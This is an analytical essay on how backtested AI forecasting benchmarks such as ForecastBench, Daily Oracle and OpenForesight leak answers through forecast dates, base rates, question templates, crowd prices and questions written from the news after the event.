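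The rule's advantage depends on how many of the Yes answers come early. If b is the base rate and e is the share of Yes answers that arrive more than a week before the deadline, the rule scores

b(1 − b)(1 − e) / (1 − be)

With a base rate of 30%, that is 0.124 when half of the Yes answers come early and 0.179 when only a fifth do.

Zou and colleagues scored true-or-false questions by the percentage answered correctly. In the example with 80% early answers, the rule is wrong only on the 60 late Yes answers, so it scores 94%. Adding negated copies would not change this if the rule accounts for the negation. If the clue had been this strong in Autocast, a program of a few lines could have matched the human crowd. Probably either the clue was weaker there, since closing times could differ from deadlines for other reasons, or the entrants used it poorly.

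Removing questions whose deadlines fall after the collection date does not help, because none of the 1,000 questions in the example has such a deadline. The tester has to choose the as-of dates differently.

### Choosing the forecast date

Several methods can be compared on the same 1,000 questions. A sound method should reproduce the frequencies a live forecaster would face, which are 30% Yes in the first half and 7.9% in the second. All the methods below give the correct frequency for the second half, but they give different frequencies for the first.

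| How the tester picks the as-of date | Yes answers among first-half forecasts |
|---|---|
| The day before the question closed | 100% |
| A random date between opening and resolution | 43.5% |
| A random date between opening and deadline, dropped if the question had already resolved | 30% |
| Fixed fractions of the time from opening to deadline, dropped if the question had already resolved | 30% |
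| One calendar date for every question open that day | 30% |

A question that ends halfway through always gets its forecast date in the first half, while a question that runs to the deadline gets one there only half the time. The first half therefore contains 240 forecasts on questions that end early and 380 on the others. Of these 620 forecasts, 270 (43.5%) are on questions that resolve Yes.

The random dates the entrant proposed solve the problem only if the tester draws them from the period each question was scheduled to stay open. If a date falls after the question resolved, the tester has to discard it. Drawing again until a date fits would avoid losing questions, but it would bring the bias back.

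As-of dates spaced evenly between a question's opening and its actual resolution have the same flaw as random ones. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, used five such dates for each of 322 prediction-market questions to test a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. They showed the model only the originally posted closing date, which hides the resolution date itself, but the as-of dates still depend on it.

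In the example with 1,000 questions, a forecaster that exploited this dependence would improve its score by about 0.011. On their market questions, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.126, OpenAI's o3 model 0.132 and the market price 0.111. An effect of 0.011 would be larger than the system's lead over o3, but o3 was given the same dates and could have used the same clue, and there is no evidence that either did. The system still scored worse than the market, whose traders had no such clue, and Alur and colleagues report that it did well in a small live test, where this kind of leakage is impossible.

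In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye and colleagues use three to ten dates for each market, with more for markets that stayed open longer. They divide the time from the opening until two days before the recorded close into equal periods and pick one day from each. The two-day gap keeps out news reports that already reveal the outcome. But if a market closed early because the event had happened, the dates still depend on when it happened.

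Within each stretch, Ye and colleagues favour days with large price movements and, to a lesser extent, days with a lot of news. A live forecaster could not choose dates this way, because nobody knows which day of a month will have the largest price movement until the month is over. A model could infer from the chosen date that something important has just happened, but not which answer the event supports.

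Their results suggest that models gained little from the dates alone. The 12 models' average Brier score stayed flat as events went on when they had no search tools, but improved from 0.670 over the first third to 0.606 over the last when they did. This reassurance is limited, because 190 of the 230 test events had several possible answers, and an early close points less clearly to one of several answers than it does to Yes on a yes-or-no question.

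### The schedule of Halawi and colleagues

Halawi and colleagues saw the problem and avoided it by computing their dates from the scheduled close. If L is the number of days from a question's opening to its scheduled close, they make the kth of five forecasts this many days after opening:

(L − 1)^(k/5)

The gaps between dates grow as the question ages, because questions are often most active soon after opening and some scheduled closing dates are far too late. On average, questions in the data were scheduled to stay open for about 70 days but resolved after 42.

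The Harrow Bridge question has 355 days between its opening and its deadline. If we ignore the model's knowledge cutoff, the question's five forecasts would fall about 3, 10, 34, 109 and 354 days after opening. The bridge reopened on day 124, so the tester would drop the last date and keep day 109 as the final forecast, without adding another just before the reopening. The first four dates would have been the same if the bridge had stayed shut, so they give no information about what happened later.

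Halawi and colleagues kept 86% of the dates across their data. They note that placing the dates between opening and resolution instead would leak information, although it would give every question the same number of forecasts.

Averaging the scores first over each question's dates and then over the questions leaves a small distortion. Each forecast counts for a quarter of its question's score if the question kept four dates, but a fifth if it kept all five. Questions that resolve early keep fewer dates and mostly resolve Yes, so this gives extra weight to early forecasts on events that happened.

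If each early question in the 1,000-question example loses only its last date, the weighted share of Yes answers at each of the first four dates is 34% instead of 30%. A forecaster that raised its early forecasts to match would gain only about 0.001. The gain could be larger in Halawi and colleagues' data, because they dropped 14% of the dates, compared with about 5% here. Giving every forecast equal weight removes the distortion, but makes longer-lived questions count for more. Reporting the score separately for each date also removes the distortion.

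Separate scores for each date are also useful because a tester could otherwise make either the system or the crowd look better by choosing when to compare them. On the questions used for tuning, Halawi and colleagues' system beat the crowd at the first three dates and lost to it at the last two.

Forecast dates also complicate comparisons between benchmarks. Halawi and colleagues' system reached 71.5% accuracy. They argue that this was a clear advance on the Autocast results because their questions were harder, citing the crowd's accuracy of only 77.0%. But that crowd figure is an average over several dates, most of them early in a question's life, whereas the Autocast figure comes from the crowd's last forecast before closing. The earlier dates alone would have lowered the crowd's accuracy, though the questions may also have been harder.

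### One date for every question

The simplest way to keep outcomes from influencing the as-of date is to use the same calendar date for every question. ForecastBench (*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities*, 2024) does this in live testing by making all forecasts for a question set due on the same day. A backtest can do the same by taking every question that was open on, say, 1 March 2025 and had a deadline before the collection date. The as-of date is then the same whether a question resolved the next day or ran to its deadline, so it carries no information about the answer.

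However, the forecasts all share the same news and surprises. If two countries unexpectedly sign a ceasefire on 5 March, it may change the outcomes of dozens of related questions, and a model that happened to be optimistic about peace will look better than it is. Repeating the test on several well-spaced calendar dates reduces this problem but requires more forecasts. Long-lived questions will appear on more than one of those dates, so the tester should not count forecasts on the same question as independent evidence.

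## What outcome rates and question templates give away on Polymarket, Manifold and ForecastBench

Even when a question's dates are sound, its subject and wording can hint at the answer. Users of each platform have favourite subjects and standard ways of phrasing questions, and more questions resolve No than Yes. A model that has learned these patterns can do better than chance without knowing anything about the event. Using them is fair if someone forecasting live could have known them too, but it is leakage if they show up only in data gathered afterwards.

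### How often the answer is Yes

People who write forecasting questions mostly ask whether something notable will happen, and usually it doesn't. Only 17% of markets in the Polymarket pool from which Ye and colleagues built *Hindcast* resolved Yes. Other counts are closer to even. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) counted outcomes up to the end of 2025 on Polymarket and on Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) sampled Manifold in October 2026. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, cites a much older rate for Metaculus, 29% as of late 2019.

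| Sample | Resolved Yes | Score from always forecasting that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, *Hindcast* pool | 17% | 0.141 |
| Polymarket, politics | 30.7% | 0.213 |
| Polymarket, sports | 35.3% | 0.228 |
| Polymarket, cryptocurrency | 44.3% | 0.247 |
| Kalshi, all subjects | 38.1% | 0.236 |
| Kalshi, weather | 24.0% | 0.182 |
| Manifold, public events | 41.9% | 0.243 |
| Metaculus, late 2019 | 29% | 0.206 |

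The last column gives the Brier score for always forecasting the base rate. For the *Hindcast* pool, this is 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.141. A model that scores 0.20 therefore shows some skill on a balanced set, where the best constant forecast scores 0.25, but does worse than the base-rate forecast on the *Hindcast* pool.

Polymarket's base rate of Yes answers ranges from 17% to 44%, depending on which markets a researcher samples, and cryptocurrency markets make up 63% of Le's three-subject sample. A live forecaster can fairly use the rate from earlier markets of the same kind, but a rate for the whole platform may be badly wrong.

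Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, show how much the baseline matters. They gave models 3,000 Polymarket questions with no search tools or background. On questions that resolved after mid-2025, four Claude models released that year had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25, and always answering the base rate scored 0.216. Knowing only the base rate was therefore enough to get more than half of the Claude models' lead of about 0.06 over always answering 0.5. The smaller of two Qwen models scored 0.234, which is better than always answering 0.5 but worse than always answering the base rate.

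The constant forecast also had a small unfair advantage, because Li and colleagues set it to the Yes rate of the same questions they scored it on. Its score of 0.216 implies that about 32% of those questions resolved Yes. A constant forecast of 40.4%, Le's overall Polymarket rate, would have scored about 0.008 worse.

The wording of platform questions seems to add only a little to this. Paleka and colleagues trained a weak classifier on balanced sets of question texts, and it got 55% right on Metaculus and 59% on Manifold.

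### One event split into many markets

Polymarket often turns one event into several yes-or-no markets. An election with ten candidates becomes ten markets, and at most one can resolve Yes. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) counted 614,883 traded markets across 255,427 events, or about 2.4 per event.

When an event is split into a separate question for each possible outcome, a constant low forecast scores better as the number of outcomes grows. Paleka and colleagues imagine a papal conclave with 100 cardinals and a question about each. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.0099 without any information about the candidates.

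A backtested model can fairly count the options, because a live forecaster sees the same list. But a list downloaded later can leak information. If someone added an eleventh candidate to an election market after the as-of date, the addition suggests that this candidate's chances had risen. The tester should show the options as they stood on the as-of date. Averaging the scores within each event before averaging across events also helps, since otherwise a conclave with a hundred candidates counts a hundred times.

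### Ladders and repeated questions

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested models on the question "S&P 500 above 6050 on June 13?" A platform can post the same question with thresholds of 5,950, 6,000 and 6,100, which show roughly where the question writers expected the index to be. A live forecaster can use that information if the thresholds were there on the as-of date. But if the platform adds higher thresholds as the index climbs, a question about 6,500 shows that the index went up.

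Deadlines form ladders too, and *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) includes them among the Polymarket features its market-analysis program checks for. Suppose a platform asks whether the Harrow Bridge will reopen by 30 June 2025 and whether it will reopen by 31 December, and a benchmark's makers collect both as resolved questions on 1 September. The June question is sound by itself, because either answer would have been known by then. But the December question could have resolved by then only if the bridge had reopened. A model that sees both questions can infer this, which makes a Yes on the June question much more likely. The makers have to remove the December question before the model sees either.

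Some questions return every few weeks with new dates. Past versions give a live forecaster an excellent base rate, but later versions leak information about earlier ones. A model trained on October's outcome should not be tested on September's version of the same question, because the two outcomes may share a cause. Paleka and colleagues give a similar example of a model that learns who won an election and then has to predict the primaries.

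Repeated questions also make a dataset look larger than it is. For its training and validation data, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) kept only one release date and one resolution date for each underlying ForecastBench question.

### Personal questions on Manifold

Manifold users can open markets about their own lives, such as "Will I go to the gym today?" The person who asks controls the outcome, can trade on it, and usually decides how the market resolves. Chen and colleagues studied 6,150 of these markets and found that 45.0% resolved Yes, a slightly higher rate than for markets about public events.

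Traders were still too optimistic about each other's personal markets. Those with a final price of 50% resolved Yes only 39% of the time, compared with 47% for markets about public events at the same price. A live forecaster could learn this pattern from older markets and lower the forecast, so using it is fair. But a correction that Chen and colleagues fitted to markets resolved before 2025 improved later forecasts by only 1.5%. The person who asked the question has the useful information, and much of it reaches the price only in the final day of trading.

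On Manifold, anyone can look up how a person's earlier goals turned out, and a live forecaster should. Using that record is riskier in a backtest, because a copy downloaded after the question's deadline may include the answer the model is supposed to predict.

Benchmark makers usually try to remove personal and trivial questions. Karkar and Chopra narrowed about 10,000 questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold to 392. The initial set included "Daily coinflip" and a market on whether its own price would close above 50%.

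### Filters on popularity

The usual way to remove trivial questions is to require a minimum trading volume or number of forecasters. Paleka and colleagues found that in every month from July to December 2024, more than half of the resolved Manifold questions had fewer than 12 forecasters. They warn that these minimums also remove many reasonable questions, especially those that resolve quickly.

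Filtering questions by popularity can change the share of Yes answers. Take 100 questions, each scheduled to run for 20 weeks and gaining two forecasters a week. Thirty resolve Yes, ten of them before the end of the sixth week. Requiring at least 12 forecasters removes those ten, leaving 20 Yes answers and 70 No answers, so the share of Yes falls from 30% to 22%. This works against early-resolution bias, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel. A popularity filter can also raise the share of Yes if news that the event has happened brings in a rush of traders just before the market closes.

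In both cases the filter uses information from after the as-of date. On the day a question opens, nobody knows whether it will last long enough to attract 12 forecasters. The tester can avoid the problem by counting only the forecasters who had arrived by the as-of date, since a live forecaster could also have seen that number.

### Later edits to the question

Suppose that on 12 May 2025 the Harrow Bridge question's author adds a clarification: "One open lane in each direction counts as reopened." Hardly anyone would add this unless a partial reopening was close. A model that sees the clarification when making a forecast dated 1 March has information that no live forecaster had on that date. There would be no leak if the author had added it in February.

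The tester therefore needs a copy of the text from the as-of date or earlier. For each forecasting round, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) saves the question, its background and the platform's resolution criteria in a file marked with the date it was generated. Later edits to the platform's page do not change that file. But the file also contains the address of the page where the answer will appear. This is harmless while the question is open, but anyone who reuses the file for a backtest with a web-browsing model should delete the address.

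### ForecastBench's templates

Half of the 500 questions in each ForecastBench round come from forecasting platforms. A program generates the other half from five public data sources, using a few templates.

| Source | What the templates ask | A simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| ACLED, a database of conflict and protest | Will a country have more riots, for example, in the 30 days before the resolution date than its 30-day average over the past 360 days? | Somewhat below 50%, because a few violent months pull up the average |
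| ACLED | Will it have more than ten times as many as that average plus one? | Almost certainly not |
| Yahoo Finance | Will a share close higher than on the day forecasts were due? | Slightly above 50% |
| FRED, a database of economic statistics | Will an interest rate or another series have risen? | Follow the recent trend |
| DBnomics, a collection of public statistics | Will a French weather station record a higher daily average temperature than on the day forecasts were due? | Go by the season |
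| Wikipedia | Will a swimmer still hold a world record? Will a disease have a vaccine? | Assume that nothing changes |

On some weather questions, such a rule can produce a near-certain forecast. One record gives an average temperature of 17.95°C at Abbeville, in northern France, on 12 July 2024, and one of its resolution dates is 17 January 2025. Anybody who knows that January is colder than July can forecast a probability close to zero that the later date will be warmer.

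In an invented example, five templates appear equally often, and their questions resolve Yes 1%, 2%, 40%, 52% and 95% of the time. The overall rate is 38%, and forecasting 38% for every question gives a Brier score of 0.236. Forecasting each template's own rate instead lowers the average score to 0.113, which removes more than half of the error without using any news.

None of this is leakage as long as the rates come from old data, because the rules work just as well in live forecasting. (Turning old rounds into a backtest can also leak answers through the resolution dates, which is a separate fault.)

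The templates affect what a good score means. Paleka and colleagues argue that much of ForecastBench measures skill at predicting a few time series rather than general judgement about world events. They point out that about half of its stock of questions concerns conflict counts, although the test itself is less unbalanced because Karger and colleagues draw equal numbers from each source. Knowing when to rely on a base rate is part of forecasting, but a model could do very well on swimming records and January temperatures without being any good at predicting whether a ceasefire will hold. Publishing the score for each template beside the score of a simple rule would show how much the model had added.

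### The crowd forecast in the prompt

For questions from forecasting platforms, ForecastBench can also give the model a crowd forecast, which Karger and colleagues call the "freeze value." It is the price or community forecast on the day they generated the questions, ten days before forecasts are due. Anyone could have looked it up, so it doesn't count as leakage.

In ForecastBench's first published results, including freeze values in the prompt improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on platform questions from 0.133 to 0.107. Its score on the template questions was 0.138 with or without them.

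The scoring method probably contributed to that gain. Karger and colleagues compared each forecast on a platform question with the latest crowd forecast until the question resolved. If a model was given a price of 0.40 and the price was 0.45 on the day of scoring, a forecast of 0.40 scored 0.0025, regardless of how the question later resolved.

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger of ForecastBench reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that models were copying the market prices in their prompts. GPT-4.5, which led all other models on platform questions, made forecasts that had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. ForecastBench has a second leaderboard for models that receive no crowd forecast and no tools. The researchers point out that a model that can search the web may find the price by itself.

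*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous forum writer, calculates the score a forecaster would get by copying the price supplied with each question. ForecastBench now reports scores on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores about 50. As of 11 August 2026, copying the price would have scored 70.93 on platform questions, at least as high as 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries. The benchmark's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even with the price they typically did worse than copying it.

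This bears on the claim in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which makes the benchmark. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. Their median forecast scored 75.6 on platform questions, and the best AI system scored 76.6. Both scores are above the score for copying the market price, and the superforecasters had seen the prices too. But after Dominus corrected for having tested 527 forecasters, none beat the market price by a statistically significant margin.

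When a model matches the crowd, its score doesn't show whether it is an excellent independent forecaster or only repeated the crowd forecast in its prompt. Dominus notes that even a forecast very close to the market price does not prove copying, since a good forecaster would often agree with a good market. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every model the crowd forecast and measuring how much the model improves on it, so that copying gets no credit.

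The date of a market price is critical in a backtest. Chen and colleagues found that the final prices of Manifold markets on public events had a Brier score of 0.049, and 83% of those prices were below 20% or above 80%. Manifold's sample record has a single probability field, so a copy saved after a market closes would hold a late price, and passing that field to the model would give away most of the answers.

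### Balancing the outcomes

A tester can stop constant forecasts from looking skilful by choosing equal numbers of Yes and No questions. Ye and colleagues did this for *Hindcast*, whose final set has 106 Yes answers and 110 No answers. On a balanced set, always answering 0.17 scores 0.359, which is worse than always answering 0.5.

To raise the share of Yes from 17% to 50%, the tester has to use the answers to choose the questions, keeping Yes questions 4.9 times as often as No questions (0.83 / 0.17). If the choice depends on nothing else, this multiplies the odds of Yes by 4.9 for every kind of question.

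| Chance of Yes on the platform | Share of Yes in the balanced set |
|---|---|
| 2% | 9% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 17% | 50% |
| 50% | 83% |

Honest forecasts look far too low in the balanced set. On questions with a 10% chance of Yes, a forecast of 0.35 gets a better score (0.228) than a forecast of 0.10 (0.291), but only because it allows for the tester's selection, which a live forecaster had no reason to do. Balancing therefore stops rewarding forecasters for always leaning towards No and starts rewarding them for leaning towards Yes. It also makes the crowd look worse than it was, because traders set their prices for the platform's real mix of outcomes. A model that leans towards Yes could beat the market's score on a balanced set but lose money trading in that market.

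Autocast balanced its true-or-false questions differently, by adding a negated copy of each. This keeps honest forecasts correct, because a 10% chance that a bridge reopens is a 90% chance that it stays shut. But a program that recognises the negated copies could answer 0.17 to the originals and 0.83 to the copies. If the originals resolved Yes as rarely as the *Hindcast* pool, the program would again score 0.141.

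The simplest alternative is to keep the natural mix of Yes and No questions and print the constant forecast's score next to the model's, as Li and colleagues do. If running the models is expensive, the tester can use a balanced set to avoid paying for hundreds of easy No answers, then give each No question 4.9 times the weight of a Yes question in the average. This weighting restores the original mix, so the tester again needs to report the constant forecast's score.

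## Questions written from the news after the event in Daily Oracle and OpenForesight

People who post questions on forecasting platforms don't know the answers yet, which is a great advantage for a backtest, but good platform questions are scarce. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) point out in *Are LLMs Prescient?* that Halawi and colleagues started with 50,343 platform questions and ended with only 5,516 that had resolved and were good enough to use.

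Back-generated questions, like the one about the honey lorry on the Harrow Bridge, are much easier to produce, because a language model can write thousands of them from news articles. Dai and colleagues used the method to build Daily Oracle, a benchmark that grows every day. The version they tested has 31,510 questions about events from 2020 to 2024. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, 2025) used it to build OpenForesight, a set of 52,183 questions for training models to forecast.

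### How the news gives the answer away

Paleka and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Daily Oracle question that asks whether somebody will discover a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street, Detroit, in early November 2024. The question exists only because the event made the news, so a forecaster who knows that the questions are written from news stories can answer Yes without knowing anything about Detroit. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of Daily Oracle's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they call this judgement subjective.

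Exact figures can also reveal the answer. Another question is whether a recall of apple juice containing arsenic will grow to several brands and 133,500 cases. The number comes from the report of the recall, so the answer is Yes.

A question can also reveal part of its answer by assuming that an event happened. Daily Oracle asks which of four states will report the second known human case of bird flu in the United States by March 2024. A live forecaster would first have to judge whether there would be a second case. Suppose the chance of a second case was 20%, and the chance that it would be in Texas, if it occurred, was 30%. The live probability of a second case in Texas was then 6%. In the benchmark it is 30%, because the question reveals that the case occurred.

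Other events never become questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a company that shuts down in early 2025. In 2024, an analyst could sensibly have asked what its revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025, and the answer would have been zero. But newspapers write less about a company once it has closed, so a model that generates questions from the news is unlikely to produce that one. A forecaster who always assumes that companies survive would do better on such a benchmark than in live forecasting.

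### How Daily Oracle makes its questions

For each day, Dai and colleagues take six articles from a collection of mainstream American news. They pick three at random and three from the day's most widely covered stories. Language models do the rest:

1. A model summarises the article and picks out one new event. Articles that report nothing new drop out. The publication date becomes the question's resolution date.
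2. A stronger model writes two true-or-false questions and two open questions about the event. The answer to the first true-or-false question has to be Yes and the answer to the second has to be No.
3. The stronger model adds three wrong answers to each open question, which turns it into a four-choice question.
4. A cheaper model gives each question 0, 1 or 2 points on seven criteria. The question stays if it gets at least 13 of the 14 points.

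The criteria cover whether the answer is correct, knowable before publication, or too obvious, as well as leaked information, objectivity, a clear date, and public interest.

Dai and colleagues tried to prevent leakage through their prompt, which tells the model to imagine that it is questioning people from a week or a month ago and forbids information that has only just come out. In one of the prompt's examples, an article reports that archaeologists at Pompeii have uncovered violent drawings made by children. The prompt warns against asking whether the "newly discovered" sketches will go on public display, because people in the past would not have known about them. It recommends asking instead whether "children's sketches of violent scenes" will be discovered at Pompeii by May 2024.

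The recommended question has the same fault as the Detroit question. It no longer states that the sketches exist, but nobody would have thought to ask about them before they became known. The instructions cover what a question's wording presupposes, but not the choice of event.

The scoring also has no criterion for whether anyone would have asked a question before the publication date, although it deducts points if the question contains information from that date. A question that loses a single point, because a reader could infer "minor new information" from it, still meets the threshold of 13.

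Four people checked the scoring on 60 questions. Dai and colleagues measured agreement among the four with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.33 for leaked information and 0.02 for whether anyone could have known the answer before publication. Kappa can be low even when people rarely disagree, if nearly every question gets the same rating, but a value of 0.02 still gives little reason to trust that criterion.

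The criterion can fail, as it does for the paper's sample question about how many US states the path of totality would cross during the April 2024 solar eclipse. Astronomers calculate such paths years ahead, so the answer was known before the event.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that questions written from the news favour events that happened. Their main finding, that accuracy declines over time, may be less affected by this problem than the scores themselves. From the start of 2020 to the end of 2024, the models' average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on four-choice questions. Giveaways that were equally common in every year would raise the scores without creating this decline. Comparisons with the last few months are less certain, because Dai and colleagues changed the models that write and check the questions in autumn 2024.

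### Questions with the opposite answer

If every question written after the event described something that happened, a program could get a perfect score by always answering Yes. Daily Oracle avoids this by requiring a second question from each article, one whose answer is No. Paleka had used a similar method in an earlier dataset, slightly changing questions so that they resolved the other way.

These opposite-outcome variants stop a constant answer from winning, but they don't make the questions reasonable. For example, the question about the honey lorry that overturned on the Harrow Bridge could be paired with a variant about a lorry carrying olive oil, which did not overturn. A live forecaster would give both events a probability close to zero. The table compares three forecasters' Brier scores on the pair.

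| Forecaster | Honey (Yes) | Olive oil (No) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both a probability near 0, as in live forecasting | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Knows that half the answers are Yes, and says 0.5 to both | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Can also tell which version came from the article | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forecaster with the most sensible view of lorries gets the worst score. It also gets exactly half the answers right, which looks like guessing. On Daily Oracle's true-or-false questions about 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 64% right and none of the other seven models got more than 57%. Some of those low scores may reflect sensible answers to strange questions. (Two of the models fell well below 50%, mainly because they often refused to predict, which counted as a wrong answer.)

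The variants can also contain hints of what the article reported. One Daily Oracle question, whose answer is No, asks whether the prosecution's key witness in Donald Trump's hush money trial in New York will be "someone other than Michael Cohen". Someone writing before the event could have asked whether Cohen would be the key witness, but the roundabout phrasing suggests that a model generated the question from an article naming Cohen and needed the answer to be No.

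### What a classifier can learn from the question alone

Paleka and colleagues' weak classifier did far better on Daily Oracle questions than on those from Metaculus and Manifold. The classifier was DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, before the events in the test. They trained it on earlier questions and tested it on later ones. This kind of test is called a question-only baseline because the classifier sees the question's text, plus the options for four-choice questions, but no evidence.

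The last column of the table rescales the classifier's score so that chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, which makes the two formats comparable.

| Questions | Format | Chance | Classifier | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle | Four choices | 25% | Up to 80% | 73% |
| Daily Oracle's method, rebuilt with a newer model and better prompts | Four choices | 25% | 55% | 40% |
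| Manifold | Yes or no | 50% | 59% | 18% |
| Metaculus | Yes or no | 50% | 55% | 10% |

The preprint reports the Daily Oracle result inconsistently. The main text mentions accuracies above 80% on yes-or-no questions, while the appendix reports up to 80% on four-choice questions. The appendix is more likely to be right, because it describes the experiment and gives the 25% chance level. If the questions were yes-or-no, the classifier would still have covered 60% of the distance from chance to perfect accuracy, far more than on either platform.

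A score of 80% shows that the text of the questions and options contains a great deal of information about the answers. The time split makes it unlikely that the classifier had memorised the events. Much of the information may lie in the options. The correct answer comes from the article, while a model invents the other three, and Dai and colleagues admit that the invented ones may be less likely to happen. One question asks how much Apple's shares will be up for the year by the end of June 2024, and offers 149.5%, 9.7%, 19% and 27%. Anyone who knows roughly how large companies' shares behave can discard 149.5%. The drop to 55% in the rebuilt version suggests that better models and prompts remove some of the giveaways but leave many in place.

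The classifier's score reflects more than leakage. A model from 2021 contains some knowledge of the world, and training on earlier questions can add real base rates, such as how often incumbents win elections. A live forecaster could use both, and they may account for much of the modest result on Metaculus and Manifold, where people wrote the questions before the events. Paleka and colleagues believe that the classifier picks up easy shortcuts and does no meaningful forecasting, but they do not identify the shortcuts. The simplest possibility is that the correct option is more often B than A, a flaw in the file that shuffling the options would easily fix.

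A high score also doesn't prove that any other model used the same cues. When Dai and colleagues tested eight models without news articles, the best yearly average on four-choice questions was 77.7%, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on events from 2021, which its training data could have covered. GPT-4 averaged only 51.6% on events from 2024. The classifier was probably tested on a different selection of questions, so its score isn't strictly comparable with these. But the results suggest that a general-purpose model doesn't find most of the shortcuts unaided, even though a much weaker model can learn them from examples.

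A low score would not show that a benchmark is free of leakage either. A weak classifier may fail to flag a question that names one block in Detroit, while a stronger model could recognise that the question was written from a news report. The test also misses leaked information that all the options share. The bird flu question reveals that a second case occurred, but this doesn't help the classifier choose between Texas and Florida.

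### How OpenForesight filters its questions

OpenForesight asks questions without answer options, such as who will become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. A forecaster has to name an answer and give the probability that it is correct. This format avoids poorly invented options and the bias towards Yes. Two of its creators, Shashwat Goel and Jonas Geiping, also worked on Paleka and colleagues' paper. The method includes several checks for leakage.

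The articles come from a public news archive and date from June 2023 to April 2025. Forbes and the Hindustan Times supplied about three quarters of them, and CNN, Deutsche Welle and the Irish Times supplied the rest. Each question has a title, a short background and rules for how it resolves.

| Step | What happens | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | DeepSeek-V3 writes three questions for each of 248,321 articles. | 744,963 |
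| Validation | Llama 4 Maverick checks that the question looks ahead and that the article settles it with a single clear answer. | 295,274 |
| Choice of the best | The same model picks one question per article, favouring those that matter to many people. | 157,260 |
| Leakage removal | The same model rewrites passages that reveal the answer, and a program discards questions that still contain it. | 150,500 |
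| Answer type | Questions with numerical answers drop out. | 62,279 |
| Date | Only questions that resolve after 1 January 2024 stay. | 52,183 |

The prompt for the first step includes an instruction, in capital letters, that the background must not reveal the answer. Even so, over 40% of the questions that reached the fourth step, at least 63,000, contained the answer word for word. Chandak and colleagues report that the model fixed or rejected about 90% of these, and a search for the exact answer caught the rest. The step removed only 6,760 questions in total, so more than a third of those that passed it must have been reworded leaky questions.

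To check quality, Chandak and colleagues gave another model each finished question with its source article, and it answered 95% correctly. This shows that the articles support the answers, but it does not test whether the questions reveal them.

### Training with and without the leaks

Leaked answers raise the score in a test, but in training they can teach a model to extract answers from the question instead of weighing evidence.

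Chandak and colleagues compared three versions of their data by using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on each. They then tested each trained model on 207 questions that they had made from Guardian articles published in July 2025, with the leakage removed.

| Training data | Result |
|---|---|
| 30,000 questions as first written | The model got worse. |
| 30,000 questions after leakage removal, without the other filters | The model improved. |
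| 10,000 Forbes questions that had passed every step | The model improved more, with a third of the data. |

Comparing the first two versions is most informative, because they are the same size and differ mainly in whether the leaks were removed. If a training question's background contains the answer, the model can earn the reward by copying it. A model rewarded for copying on a large share of its training questions may get worse at questions whose background doesn't contain the answer.

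Chandak and colleagues write that shortcut learning is "perhaps" the cause. The 2026 conference version, *Curating the Future*, states without that qualification that unfiltered questions make models worse by teaching shortcuts. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison shows only that the leaky data did harm. A more direct test would count how often the model trained on leaky questions answers with a name taken from the background. With only 207 questions, an accuracy of around 25% also has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the difference between the two improved models is less certain than the harm from the leaks.

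This result depended on the test questions being clean. If they had also contained their answers, a model that had learned to copy would probably have scored higher despite being worse at forecasting.

There is some evidence that a model trained on the fully filtered data learns more than the question writer's habits. The final model, OpenForecaster-8B, was the most accurate of the models compared on 86 questions from FutureX, a benchmark by a different team. It also improved on Metaculus questions, but this is weaker evidence because its training had included 2,000 Metaculus questions. In a separate experiment, training only on questions written from the news did not improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

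### When the news is late

A question written from an article needs a resolution date, and the article's publication date only approximates it. In Daily Oracle's prompt, an article published on Wednesday 29 May 2024 reports that Delhi had its hottest day ever on Tuesday 28 May. A question made from this article resolves on 29 May. When Dai and colleagues let models search for news, they allow articles up to the day before the resolution date, so a report published on 28 May could reveal the answer.

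The delay can be much longer. Suppose a laboratory announces a discovery in March and a newspaper first covers it on 20 May. A question about which laboratory will make the discovery by 20 May looks like a forecast for late May, but anyone could find the answer in the specialist press in April.

OpenForesight has two safeguards against this. First, the model that writes the question also proposes a resolution date, and Chandak and colleagues take the earlier of that date and the source article's publication date as the resolution date. Second, the forecaster can see only articles published at least a month before the resolution date. These articles come from a fixed archive, which avoids the unreliable date filters of web search engines.

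The final OpenForesight test set started as 1,000 questions that a stronger model wrote from five other news outlets. Another model with web search then looked for the earliest date on which each question could have resolved. Questions were kept only if their events fell within the test period of May to August 2025, and 302 remained after a review by hand.

On average across the outlets, only about 70% of the questions had an original date within a month of the date found by the search. For many of the other 30%, the answer may have been public before the month's gap began, so a tester who finds an earlier date has to count the month back from that date.

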